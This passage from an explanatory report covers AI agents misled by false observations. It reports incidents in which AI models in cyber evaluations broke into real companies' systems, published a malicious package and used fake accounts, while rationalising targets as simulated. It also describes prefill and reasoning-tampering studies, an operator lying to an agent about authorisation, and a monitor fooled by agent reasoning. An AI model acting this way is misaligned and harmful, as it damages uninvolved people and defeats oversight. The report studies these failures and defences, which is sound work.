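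Cetoli tested only models that fit on a single 48 GB graphics processor, so the results do not cover frontier models. Among the tested models, which ranged from about 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models did not flag substitutions more reliably.

### Text planted in the model's turn

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models using prefill, text placed in a model's turn as if the model had written it. They asked about harmless preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters. A planted statement about something dangerous would have been a poor test, because a model might reject it for being dangerous without noticing that someone else had written it.

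The researchers put each question to a model in seven different wordings and kept only those it answered the same way every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, 652 of 1,527 questions passed. They then planted text in favour of the other option, in one of three places:

- In thinking tampering, the planted text was the start of a passage of reasoning that leaned towards the other option and broke off in mid-sentence.
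- In direct-answer tampering, it was roughly the first 25 words of the reply.
- In past-round tampering, it was a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final answer.

Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance. A model counted as detecting the change if it said no when asked afterwards whether all its earlier text was its own. It counted as resisting if its final answer moved away from the planted opinion.

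Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the planted texts, depending on where they were, and never flagged text it had written itself. The paper often reports balanced accuracy instead, which averages the share of planted texts that a model flags and the share of genuine texts that it accepts. The best of these results is a balanced accuracy of 67.6%, which looks better than it is because a model that flagged nothing would score 50%.

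Detection and resistance often occurred separately. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

| Tampering | Detected the text but kept its opinion | Abandoned its opinion without detecting the text |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 11% | 25% |
| Direct answer | 28% | 12% |
| Past round | 4% | 28% |

With thinking tampering, Opus 4.5 both detected the text and abandoned its opinion in about 24% of cases, and did neither in about 40%.

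A model can return to its usual opinion without any sign that it suspects tampering. In one case, the planted opening of a reply praised colour-coded folders. Opus 4.5 finished the sentence, then wrote that it would actually lean towards text labels, as if it had reconsidered. In about 40% of the replies that abandoned a planted opinion, it gave its usual answer without acknowledging the planted one. An agent that did this would often avoid the harm, but its operator would remain unaware that anyone had interfered.

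Resistance depended mainly on the planted opinion, while detection by the Claude models depended more on style. In every model tested, the odds of abandoning a planted opinion were at least six times higher when the opinion opposed the model's usual preference than when it matched. The researchers instructed each model to write planted text itself, then had a different model rephrase it without changing the argument. Rephrasing raised the odds of detection about fivefold for Opus 4.5 and more than twentyfold for Claude Haiku 4.5, but had little consistent effect on resistance.

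An attacker could exploit both patterns by planting text that imitates the agent's style and agrees with its usual views. This would remove the main clues that help the agent detect and resist planted text. The researchers found that imitating examples of a model's own replies did reduce detection.

Detection fell when the final question did not mention prefill attacks, and rose when the model could reason before answering or received a description of how prefilling works. Under the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the planted reasoning. Warning it before the conversation improved detection and resistance, but made it more likely to abandon opinions it had really expressed. In past-round tests without tampering, it did so in 12% of cases with the warning and 1% without it.

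Several other models detected almost nothing under the standard question, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B.

### Clues that have nothing to do with authorship

The 95% rate may largely reflect an odd format that an attacker with better access would not leave behind. The researchers could not plant text in Claude's hidden reasoning, so they put it in the visible reply after a tag that marks the start of reasoning. Opus 4.5 rarely produces this tag when answering a casual question. When it detected this kind of tampering and gave a reason, it cited unusual structure, mostly the tag, 97% of the time.

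Formatting also affected the results on longer records of agents at work. When the test software reloaded conversations, it inserted hidden tags into messages written by GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 gave these tags as a reason to think the messages were not its own, and removing them changed its answers substantially.

Models also judged whether work was their own partly by whether it succeeded. When shown records of attempts to fix real software bugs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim the successful attempts than the failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work. A model that disowns its failures will appear to detect tampering whenever the planted work is poor, and it may wrongly blame an intruder for its own mistakes.

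Wang and colleagues gave models records in which the agent had already taken seriously harmful actions, and asked whether the earlier messages were their own. Opus 4.5 correctly denied writing 88% of them. The researchers had no comparable records of Opus 4.5 really behaving this way to use as a control, because such behaviour is hard to produce on demand. A model that denied writing all such messages, including its own, would score at least as well.

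Their best-controlled test avoids most of these problems. It uses 2,772 items based on ordinary conversations and compares each model's judgement of an original reply with its judgement of a replacement in the same place. Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 14 models, at 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some models can therefore tell original replies from replacements even when the rest of the conversation is the same.

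However, language models seldom notice changes to their output unprompted. When the researchers simply asked models to continue an altered conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned that an earlier reply might not be theirs, and they did so rarely. Opus 4.6 is the newest Claude model in the study, so the results do not show how later models would perform.

### Edited reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Editing it can affect the answer without changing anything the user wrote. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open models whose chains of thought outsiders can replace: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The models answered difficult science, general knowledge and mathematics questions, and the researchers altered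 half of the chains of thought.

Without a warning, the models did no better than chance at detecting the changes. When told that someone might have edited their reasoning, they usually did only slightly better, and many of the results were not statistically distinguishable from guessing. On most of the science and general knowledge tests, models did not reliably notice even that the second half of their reasoning was missing. They were similarly poor at noticing that another model's reasoning had replaced their own.

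The researchers then tested whether models detect changes better in their own reasoning than in another model's, and found no significant difference. This suggests that when a model detects an edit, it recognises that the reasoning looks abnormal, as any reader might, rather than that it differs from the model's own.

In a further test, researchers told the models what kind of change had been made and asked them to find it. On general knowledge questions, the models located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few per cent. A good paraphrase, unlike an irrelevant insertion, contains nothing out of place. In a related test, even insertions were hard to detect when the added step was on topic but did not follow from the previous one.

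Napa and colleagues also describe an earlier, informal study in which two open models rarely flagged edits but were more likely to notice those that contradicted their instructions or affected their decisions. This fits the preference tests, in which models more often resisted planted text that opposed their usual view. It also suggests that many missed edits did little harm, since a model can often reach the right answer from incomplete reasoning. Deleting a safety check would be more serious, but none of the standard edits in Napa and colleagues' study targeted one.

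These results are lower than the best ones for Claude, but the comparison is uneven because independent researchers cannot run the same test on the most capable models. The companies that offer those models do not let outsiders edit the models' hidden chains of thought.

### Questions that invite a yes

Asking a model whether it noticed anything may simply push it towards saying yes. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, demonstrated this problem by changing a model's internal activations instead of its text. They added a pattern for a concept, such as dust, to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "no", its accuracy reached 97.3% with strong injections at the first layer.

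The apparent detection was a general shift towards "yes". The same injections also moved the model towards "yes" on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. With the strongest injections at the first layer, its score for "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 on the unrelated questions.

A low false-alarm rate on untouched text does not fully answer this objection, because Llama's shift appeared only when the researchers intervened. Planted text could have a similar effect, by making a model more inclined to disown whatever it is asked about. Researchers could check this by making the same edit and then asking an unrelated question to which the answer should be no. The objection does not apply to Cetoli's benchmark, which includes no questions to the models about tampering. It matters little for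 Napa and colleagues' main results, which show little apparent detection.

Asking the model to choose among several places also avoids the problem. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten sentences and asked which one it was. Llama chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but only when the injection was in the model's early layers. So the model could use information about the injection, even though its yes-or-no answers did not show this.

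The yes-or-no experiment was based on *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey (2026), who obtained a different result with larger models. Lindsey told Claude models that he might inject a thought and asked them to report it. A reply counted as a success only if it detected the injection, identified the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The order mattered because a model that mentioned the concept first could have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

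Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions under injection and found no increase in "yes" answers. A general push towards "yes" therefore explains the small Llama model's answers but, on this evidence, not those of Opus 4.1. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also reports findings that are hard to reconcile with such a push. It cautions that injecting concepts is highly artificial and may not involve the same mechanisms as other kinds of introspection. Nobody edits an agent's activations in ordinary use, and even in these favourable experimental conditions Opus 4.1 failed about four times out of five.

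### Comparing a reply with an earlier plan

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the case of an edited message. A model read a sentence and was asked to say what word came to mind. Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said that the word was an accident.

The model could have given this answer from reading alone, since "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. Lindsey therefore repeated the test and injected the concept of bread into the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the planted word appeared. Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as intentional much more often. Injecting an unrelated concept did not have this effect, nor did injecting bread after the planted word. The conversation was the same in every version, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its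 earlier internal state.

When Opus 4.1 accepted a planted word, it also invented a reason for thinking of it. In one example it confidently gave a plausible reason, while in the "bread" example it backed away from its explanation as too strange. The invented explanations in Cetoli's tests could have been guesses from the text, but these examples show that a model can also give a false explanation of why it wrote something when its internal state appears to support that explanation.

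Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, traced a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, planted an opening about haggis in its answer, and then asked whether someone had supplied that opening. In the five subject areas where short planted openings reliably triggered detection, the model gave a probability of 56% to 99% that someone had.

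A model stores some of its calculations about each token for later use. After Llama had written its answer, the researchers left the text unchanged but replaced the stored calculations for the original question with those for a question that specifically asked about haggis. The probability that Llama reported a planted opening fell below 1% in four areas and to 16% in the fifth. The opposite change made Llama deny writing answers it had written. The researchers could induce this denial in all eight subject areas, though not always at the same point in the reply. Llama was apparently comparing the subject of its answer with a plan it had stored while reading the question.

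The paper also found a form of recognition that does not depend on what a model reports. The researchers measured entropy, the average surprisal that a model expects from its next token:

H = −Σ p ln p

Five models each read answers to the same 20 prompts, written by themselves and by the other four. A sum over every possible next token measured each model's confidence about how to continue, with lower values meaning more confidence. Each model was most confident when reading its own answers. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Llama did not show the effect before the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

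Unexpected words raised entropy, and so did artificially strengthening the model's internal signal of surprise. But this signal did not produce Llama's reports about planted text. The report stayed the same when the researchers applied only the part of their change that corresponded to surprise and entropy, and reversed when they applied only the remainder. This may help explain why Cetoli's models could show a large rise in surprisal but seldom mention that anything was wrong. Llama, at least, seems to compare the text with its plan only when it is about to report.

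The version without assistant training was about as sensitive to unexpected words when it read ordinary web pages. This is further reason not to treat a rise in surprisal as a sign that a model has recognised interference with its own output.

These experiments are the best evidence that a model can do more than spot strange text, but the ability they reveal is narrow. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested the comparison with a stored plan on one model, using eight pairs of simple prompts. They did not test agents whose records mix their own words with tool results and documents. Lindsey writes that the mechanisms may be shallow and specialised, and that his experiments do not directly show that a model represents its own state as its own. A mismatch between a model's plan and its text is some evidence that something is wrong, but it does not reveal who changed the text or whether the plan itself is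 genuine.

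## Agents told that real systems are a simulation

If operators wrongly tell the tank controller that its tank is simulated, it may flood a real room even though its gauge is accurate. Unlike a false tool result, a false briefing can mislead an agent whose readings are all true. The agent misjudges what the readings refer to and how much care they call for.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that models in its own tests had been told that real systems were a simulation. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. They measure how capable a model would be as a hacker, so the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products.

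Anthropic told the models in its prompts that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Neither company knew about the connection.

Anthropic discovered the incidents only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had compromised the systems of three organisations. The first review missed some transcripts. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

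### How the three models reasoned

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with its assigned target, a fictional company, then came across a real company with almost the same name. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real but continued. It extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

Anthropic later paused the record of the most aggressive run at various points and questioned the model. Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. It had wrongly assumed, without checking, that it had permission, because it thought the company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

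Claude Mythos 5 considered that the internet might be real, then convinced itself that it was not. The exercise included documents instructing employees to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The model published a malicious package under that name, and 15 real systems installed it in less than an hour before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to access the firm's database.

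Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates and the system clock gave the year as 2026. Neither is a good reason, since people use a model after its training data end, and it should expect later dates and some unfamiliar certificates on a real computer. The model then interpreted new evidence to fit this conclusion. When the security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

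The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could have read the evidence better. They showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run, without the surrounding text, and the copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Up to 88% of its answers to questions acknowledged a possible effect on the real world shortly after it chose its plan, but almost none did by the time it published the package.

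The third model, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, ended its attack on its own. Its assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and used about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet was real. One certificate matched the genuine one exactly, but some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It mistook neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets and broke into one company's system. Much later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

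The model may have stopped only by luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. When Anthropic replayed its earlier deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

The three models can't be ranked from these incidents, because each had a different exercise and met different evidence, and two of the incidents consist of a single run. In July, Anthropic noted that only its newest model had stopped, but warned that this was not a controlled comparison. Its later replays were a fairer comparison because they put several models at the same decision points, although each model had to continue from another model's actions. In those replays, Claude Opus 5 always held back at the point where Mythos 5 had chosen its plan, but almost never at the point where the research model had begun to attack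 its neighbours.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models that they had no internet access, and thought it was arguably reasonable for them to believe that what they found was a simulation. But it admitted that Mythos 5 had fallen short regardless of what the model believed, because it went to such lengths to register with PyPI. The model needed an email address to register. To get one, it searched for a phone number and tried to find money to pay for it.

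In September, Anthropic revised this interpretation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had said. It now identified two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpret evidence in whatever way lets them continue the task. Much of the support for the revised interpretation comes from replays in which the researchers edited the record and let the model continue.

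| Model | Edit to the record | Replays in which the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Certificates and similar signs of a real system | About 45% |
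| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | 0% |

The signs of a real system made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that the internet might be real (from about 11% of replays to 88%), but it went ahead just as often. The explicit line stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

These results give some support to both readings. Explicit statements strongly influenced the models, so a false statement from the operator could do real damage. But a careful agent would have stopped based on the evidence, without being told, as a human tester probably would have when they had to find a phone number to register with PyPI.

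A separate incident suggests that Mythos 5 can behave this way even without a mistaken briefing about internet access. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed.

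AISI then studied the behaviour in simulated copies of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that the model never gave mistaken justifications for thinking that a target was real. If the model were simply confused, it should have made errors in both directions.

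AISI also edited the model's summary of its earlier work to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, which seems to conflict with the last row of the table. The position of the statement may explain the difference. In another of Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the task's scope was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

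Outside critics have focused on how the companies ran their tests. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on the July disclosure, called such evaluations "a spectacularly risky business" that needs close observation. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the recent incidents as one kind of event. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic connected its tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. He says all three cases lacked monitoring.

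However, a monitor can make the same mistake as the agent. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor based on another language model, which flagged only about 1% of the actions because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning would not work in every case, because the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing.

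Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can examine it. In September, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. A METR review from October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers Anthropic's August risk report rather than the incidents, and relies solely on that report. Anthropic corrected two details of its September account the day after publishing it: the research model had entered one neighbouring system rather than several, and PyPI had removed the package in under an hour rather than about 90 minutes.

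### When the operator is lying

In November 2025, Anthropic had reported a case in which the deception was deliberate. A group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The operators told the model it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. They also split the campaign into small tasks that each looked harmless.

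The spies lied about the purpose of the work and their right to do it. This case is therefore closer to that of Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was real and assumed that it had permission, than to that of Mythos 5. Checking only whether the target was real would not have protected an agent against the spies' lie. Asking the operator is also much less useful here. Anthropic's staff would have wanted to know that their exercise had reached a real company, but a spy can answer any question about authorisation with another lie.

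### Deciding whether to act

An agent does not have to be sure that a target is real before it has reason to stop. Suppose the probability that the target is real is p, that attacking a real target does harm H, and that the attack brings a gain g, such as a solved exercise. Acting is worthwhile on average only if

g > pH

Suppose the agent gains g by acting, the harm is 100 times as large if the system is real, and the probability p that it is real is 5%. The expected harm is then 5g, so acting results in an average net loss of 4g. Acting is worthwhile only if p is below 1%. The exact threshold is slightly lower, because breaking into an unrelated company does not solve the exercise, so the agent gains nothing when the system is real.

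Mythos 5 gave the same probability, 5%, when Anthropic paused its run as it was about to register an account with PyPI and asked how likely it was that the target was real. The researchers asked why it was proceeding when it had said it would not take this step against a real target. The model then called its 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. It also argued that opening an account was not yet the harmful act, which is a fair point about H for that step. But if the harm of the full attack is 100 times the gain, a probability of 1–2% is still too high to justify the attack.

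Mythos 5 often adjusted its estimate of the chance of real harm to suit an action it had already chosen. When it had admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

A very low p can be reasonable at the start of a run. Suppose operators are wrong once in every 1,000 times they describe an environment as simulated. The expected harm is then 0.1g, and the agent is right to go ahead. If it later sees something 50 times as likely on a real system as in a simulation, the odds that the target is real rise from 1:999 to 50:999, and p rises to about 5%. The agent should then stop. A clock showing the year 2026 is about equally likely in either case, so it should barely change p.

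An agent in doubt can run tests, as the research model did, but they help only if it interprets them fairly. In the replays, that model decided that the real internet was a simulation 75% of the time. Suppose an agent that starts with p at 5% has the same weakness and, generously, never mistakes a simulation for reality. If it concludes that the target is simulated, the probability that the target is real is still

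(0.05 × 0.75) / (0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8%, far above the 1% limit. Asking Anthropic's staff might not have helped immediately either, because they also believed that the environment was sealed. The question would have been useful only if it had led someone to check the network.

### Staged tests and legitimate work

An agent could avoid this calculation by treating every target as real. Testers might reply that such an agent would refuse to attack anything, so it would be useless for legitimate security work and staged exercises couldn't measure its skill.

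This reply assumes that real systems are always off limits. Professional security testers attack real systems with the owner's permission and within an agreed scope. An agent that followed the same practice could treat an exercise as real and still attack every machine named in the task. None of the prompts in the four incidents stated which systems were in scope, and in July Anthropic thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if they had. The replays of Opus 4.7 fit this view, since signs of a real company made no difference while notices forbidding access did. But stating the scope at the start may not be enough, because the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours and Mythos 5 often disregarded a reminder only three turns old.

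Other staged tests measure whether a model is willing to do harm. An agent that always assumes its situation is real is ideal for these tests, because it behaves in them as it would elsewhere. The results are harder to interpret if a model behaves worse when it believes it is in a simulation. Anthropic recreated the conditions of the incidents in a simulated exercise, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. In every harmful run, the model appeared to believe, correctly in this case, that the environment, or at least the people in it, was fake.

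Anthropic is therefore cautious about what these rates imply for real situations. A model that attacks an obvious mock-up harms nobody and may be judging its situation correctly. But Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The incidents support this advice, because Mythos 5 gave the same justification in them and it was false. Training may have encouraged the habit, since Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, where a model that assumes it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure would usually be right.

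The same ambiguity affects the evidence of improvement. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they recognise the test. If the second explanation is right, a low attack rate in a test is much weaker evidence of how a model would treat a real target.

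The worry that models will refuse legitimate work has already influenced one decision. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and gave one of them practice on impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. There was weak evidence that this practice made the model lazy, and employees found the other version much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the practice was a mistake and probably contributed to the released model's unusual misalignment. It no longer thinks the practice was a major cause of laziness.

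Caution is also easier when an agent has an acceptable way to stop. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of its target shutting down. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command to do so did not work. The model then attacked a stranger's machine.

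## Designing agents to stay safe when observations may be false

An agent can't always detect false observations, and the models in the 2026 incidents misjudged even the evidence they had. Designers can therefore add protection outside the agent: in its sensors, the program that passes it observations, and the limits on its actions. Each defence depends on an assumption about what an attacker cannot reach.

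### Several readings of one quantity

Suppose five gauges measure the water in the tank, and the true level is 50 cm. Three working gauges read 49, 50 and 51, while an attacker makes the other two read 10. The average is 34, so a controller that used it to keep the level at 50 cm would add 16 cm and flood the room. The median, which is the middle value when the readings are in order, is 49, so a controller that used it would add only 1 cm.

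If at most f of n readings are false and n is at least 2f + 1, the median stays within the range of the genuine readings, however extreme the false ones are. At least f + 1 readings are at or below the median, and at most f of them are false, so at least one genuine reading is at or below it. By the same argument, at least one genuine reading is at or above it. An attacker can still choose where in the genuine range the median falls, but that range is narrow if the gauges are accurate.

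A controller with five gauges can therefore tolerate two false readings. If the attacker also changes the 51 to 10, the readings in order are 10, 10, 10, 49 and 50. The median is now 10, and the controller adds 40 cm. Once most of the readings are false, the attacker can set the median to any value.

### Readings of different quantities

Taking a median requires several sensors that measure the same quantity, but most plants have only one or two for each. Even so, the readings of different sensors are related over time. If an upper tank drains into a lower one, the lower level rises faster when the upper tank is fuller, so a series of readings from the lower gauge contains information about both tanks.

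Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, use these relationships to recover the state when some sensors are false. They model the plant as

x(t + 1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

A describes how the state x changes from one step to the next, C gives what accurate sensors would read, and e is what the attacker adds to the readings. The attacker can add any amount to the readings of the sensors it controls but can't change the others. The ideal method searches for the starting state that explains all the recorded readings with the fewest falsified sensors.

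This method can correct q false sensors if any two different starting states would eventually produce different readings in more than 2q sensors. Suppose an attacker can falsify one sensor, and only two sensors can tell two states apart. Falsifying one of them in the first state could produce the same record as falsifying the other in the second state, so no method could determine which state was real. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives the equivalent condition that the readings must still determine the state after any 2q sensors are removed. Therefore, q must be less than half the number of sensors.

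Searching for the smallest set of false sensors can take impractically long in a large system. Fawzi and colleagues therefore use a faster method, which chooses the state that minimizes the total discrepancy with the readings. With five gauges on one tank, this gives the median, 49. Its distances from the five readings add up to 81, compared with 96 for the average, 34. In other systems, the faster method can fail on attacks that the full search would correct.

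They tested the faster method on a simulated power grid with 35 sensors, running 200 simulations for each number of attacked sensors. It recovered the state every time with up to 4 attacked sensors, and more than 90% of the time with up to 12. The researchers exempted one sensor from attack, which measures a generator's rotor angle, because the state cannot be recovered without it, so an attacker could defeat the method by attacking that sensor alone. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) reports another simulation, in which a ground vehicle drove around a square despite false signals from its motor sensors, but attacking any other sensor would have violated the condition for recovery.

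Fawzi and colleagues assume that the plant is linear, that the designers know A and C, that the sensors have no random error and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. They also prove that a better controller can't make up for too few good sensors. If any controller can bring the plant to its target quickly enough despite q false sensors, the readings contain enough information to recover the state.

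Both redundancy and secure estimation depend on counting the sensors that an attacker can falsify. Fawzi and colleagues note that an attack on a sensor may really be an attack on the link between the sensor and the controller. If all five gauges report through one network device, an attacker who controls that device can falsify all five readings. The yacht's two GPS antennas counted as one source because both received the same false signals. For a language-model agent, ten web pages that copied their figures from one database also count as one source.

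### Signed readings

Authentication protects a reading on its way from the sensor to the agent. The sensor uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each reading, then sends both. If software between the sensor and the tank controller subtracted 10 from a reading of 50, the code would no longer match, and the controller could reject the reading. The code must also cover a time or serial number, or an attacker could replay an old reading with its valid code.

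Signing sensor readings works only while the key stays secret, so manufacturers can keep it in a tamper-resistant chip inside the sensor. Which step the chip protects also matters. If Langner is right about Natanz, Stuxnet altered how an electrical signal was converted into a pressure reading, so a chip that signed the converted reading would have signed a false one.

A valid signature proves which device sent a reading, but not that the device measured the right thing. If someone moves a level sensor from the tank to a bucket, the sensor will send correctly signed readings of the bucket.

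Satellite navigation has the same weakness on a much larger scale. Europe's Galileo system now signs the navigation messages its satellites broadcast, which contain their orbits and clock times. This service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Since December 2025, newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed an OSNMA-equipped tachograph, a device that records driving times.

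Each satellite sends a message with a code and later releases the key for checking that code. A receiver can confirm that the key is genuine by tracing it back to earlier keys in the same chain. By the time an attacker learns the key, it should be too late to use it for a forged message. This works only if the receiver's clock is roughly right, and *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) describes attacks that exploit this dependence.

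ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that in field tests in Norway, receivers with OSNMA could tell genuine messages from altered ones. But a receiver calculates its position from when messages arrive as well as what they contain, so an attacker can change the result by delaying messages without altering them. Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so delaying a satellite's signal by that much makes the satellite seem about 300 metres farther away.

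In *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (2022), Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues built equipment for less than $1,500 that received genuine satellite signals near the target, delayed each one by a different amount and retransmitted them. Equal delays would not have changed the position, because the receiver compares the signals' arrival times with one another. The process took less than 24 milliseconds, too quick for checks on message timing to detect, and moved the reported position by up to about 4,000 km. The researchers used unsigned signals because commercial receivers could not yet check signatures. But the attack left the messages unchanged, so signed messages should still pass a signature check, and *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) likewise concludes that replayed messages can pass OSNMA's check.

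Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service addresses this gap by encrypting the signal that receivers use to measure distance. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* explains that users will download the expected signal pattern, encrypted so that only future OSNMA keys can unlock it. Receivers can then check the signal without storing any long-term secrets. According to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*, receivers first determined a real-world position with this service on 16 September 2026, during a two-hour test with five satellites. The service must still go through validation and accreditation in 2027 before it becomes operational.

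Encryption should make the 2022 attack much harder, because the attacker used publicly known codes to separate the satellites' signals. It would not necessarily prevent meaconing, which ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* describes as capturing real signals and rebroadcasting them nearby. Meaconing doesn't require the attacker to separate or decode the signals.

### Tracking where a value came from

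A language-model agent reads text from many sources, and most of that text is unsigned. Provenance tracking records where each value in an action came from, so that the harness can apply stricter checks to values from less trusted sources. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this before an agent takes an action with lasting effects, such as sending an email or making a payment.

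Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a calendar event, and an attacker has planted an instruction to email someone called Lily. Other users have good reasons to email Lily, so removing her from a list of approved addresses would stop the attack but also block legitimate messages. Agent-Sentry also checks how her address reached the agent. Here it came from untrusted content, and the user never asked for an email.

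The system first runs a classifier on the order of the agent's tool calls and the sources of their values, without interpreting the retrieved text. The classifier allows or blocks most actions. When its confidence is low, the system checks whether sensitive values, such as account numbers, are already familiar and come from trusted sources. A second language model judges the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request.

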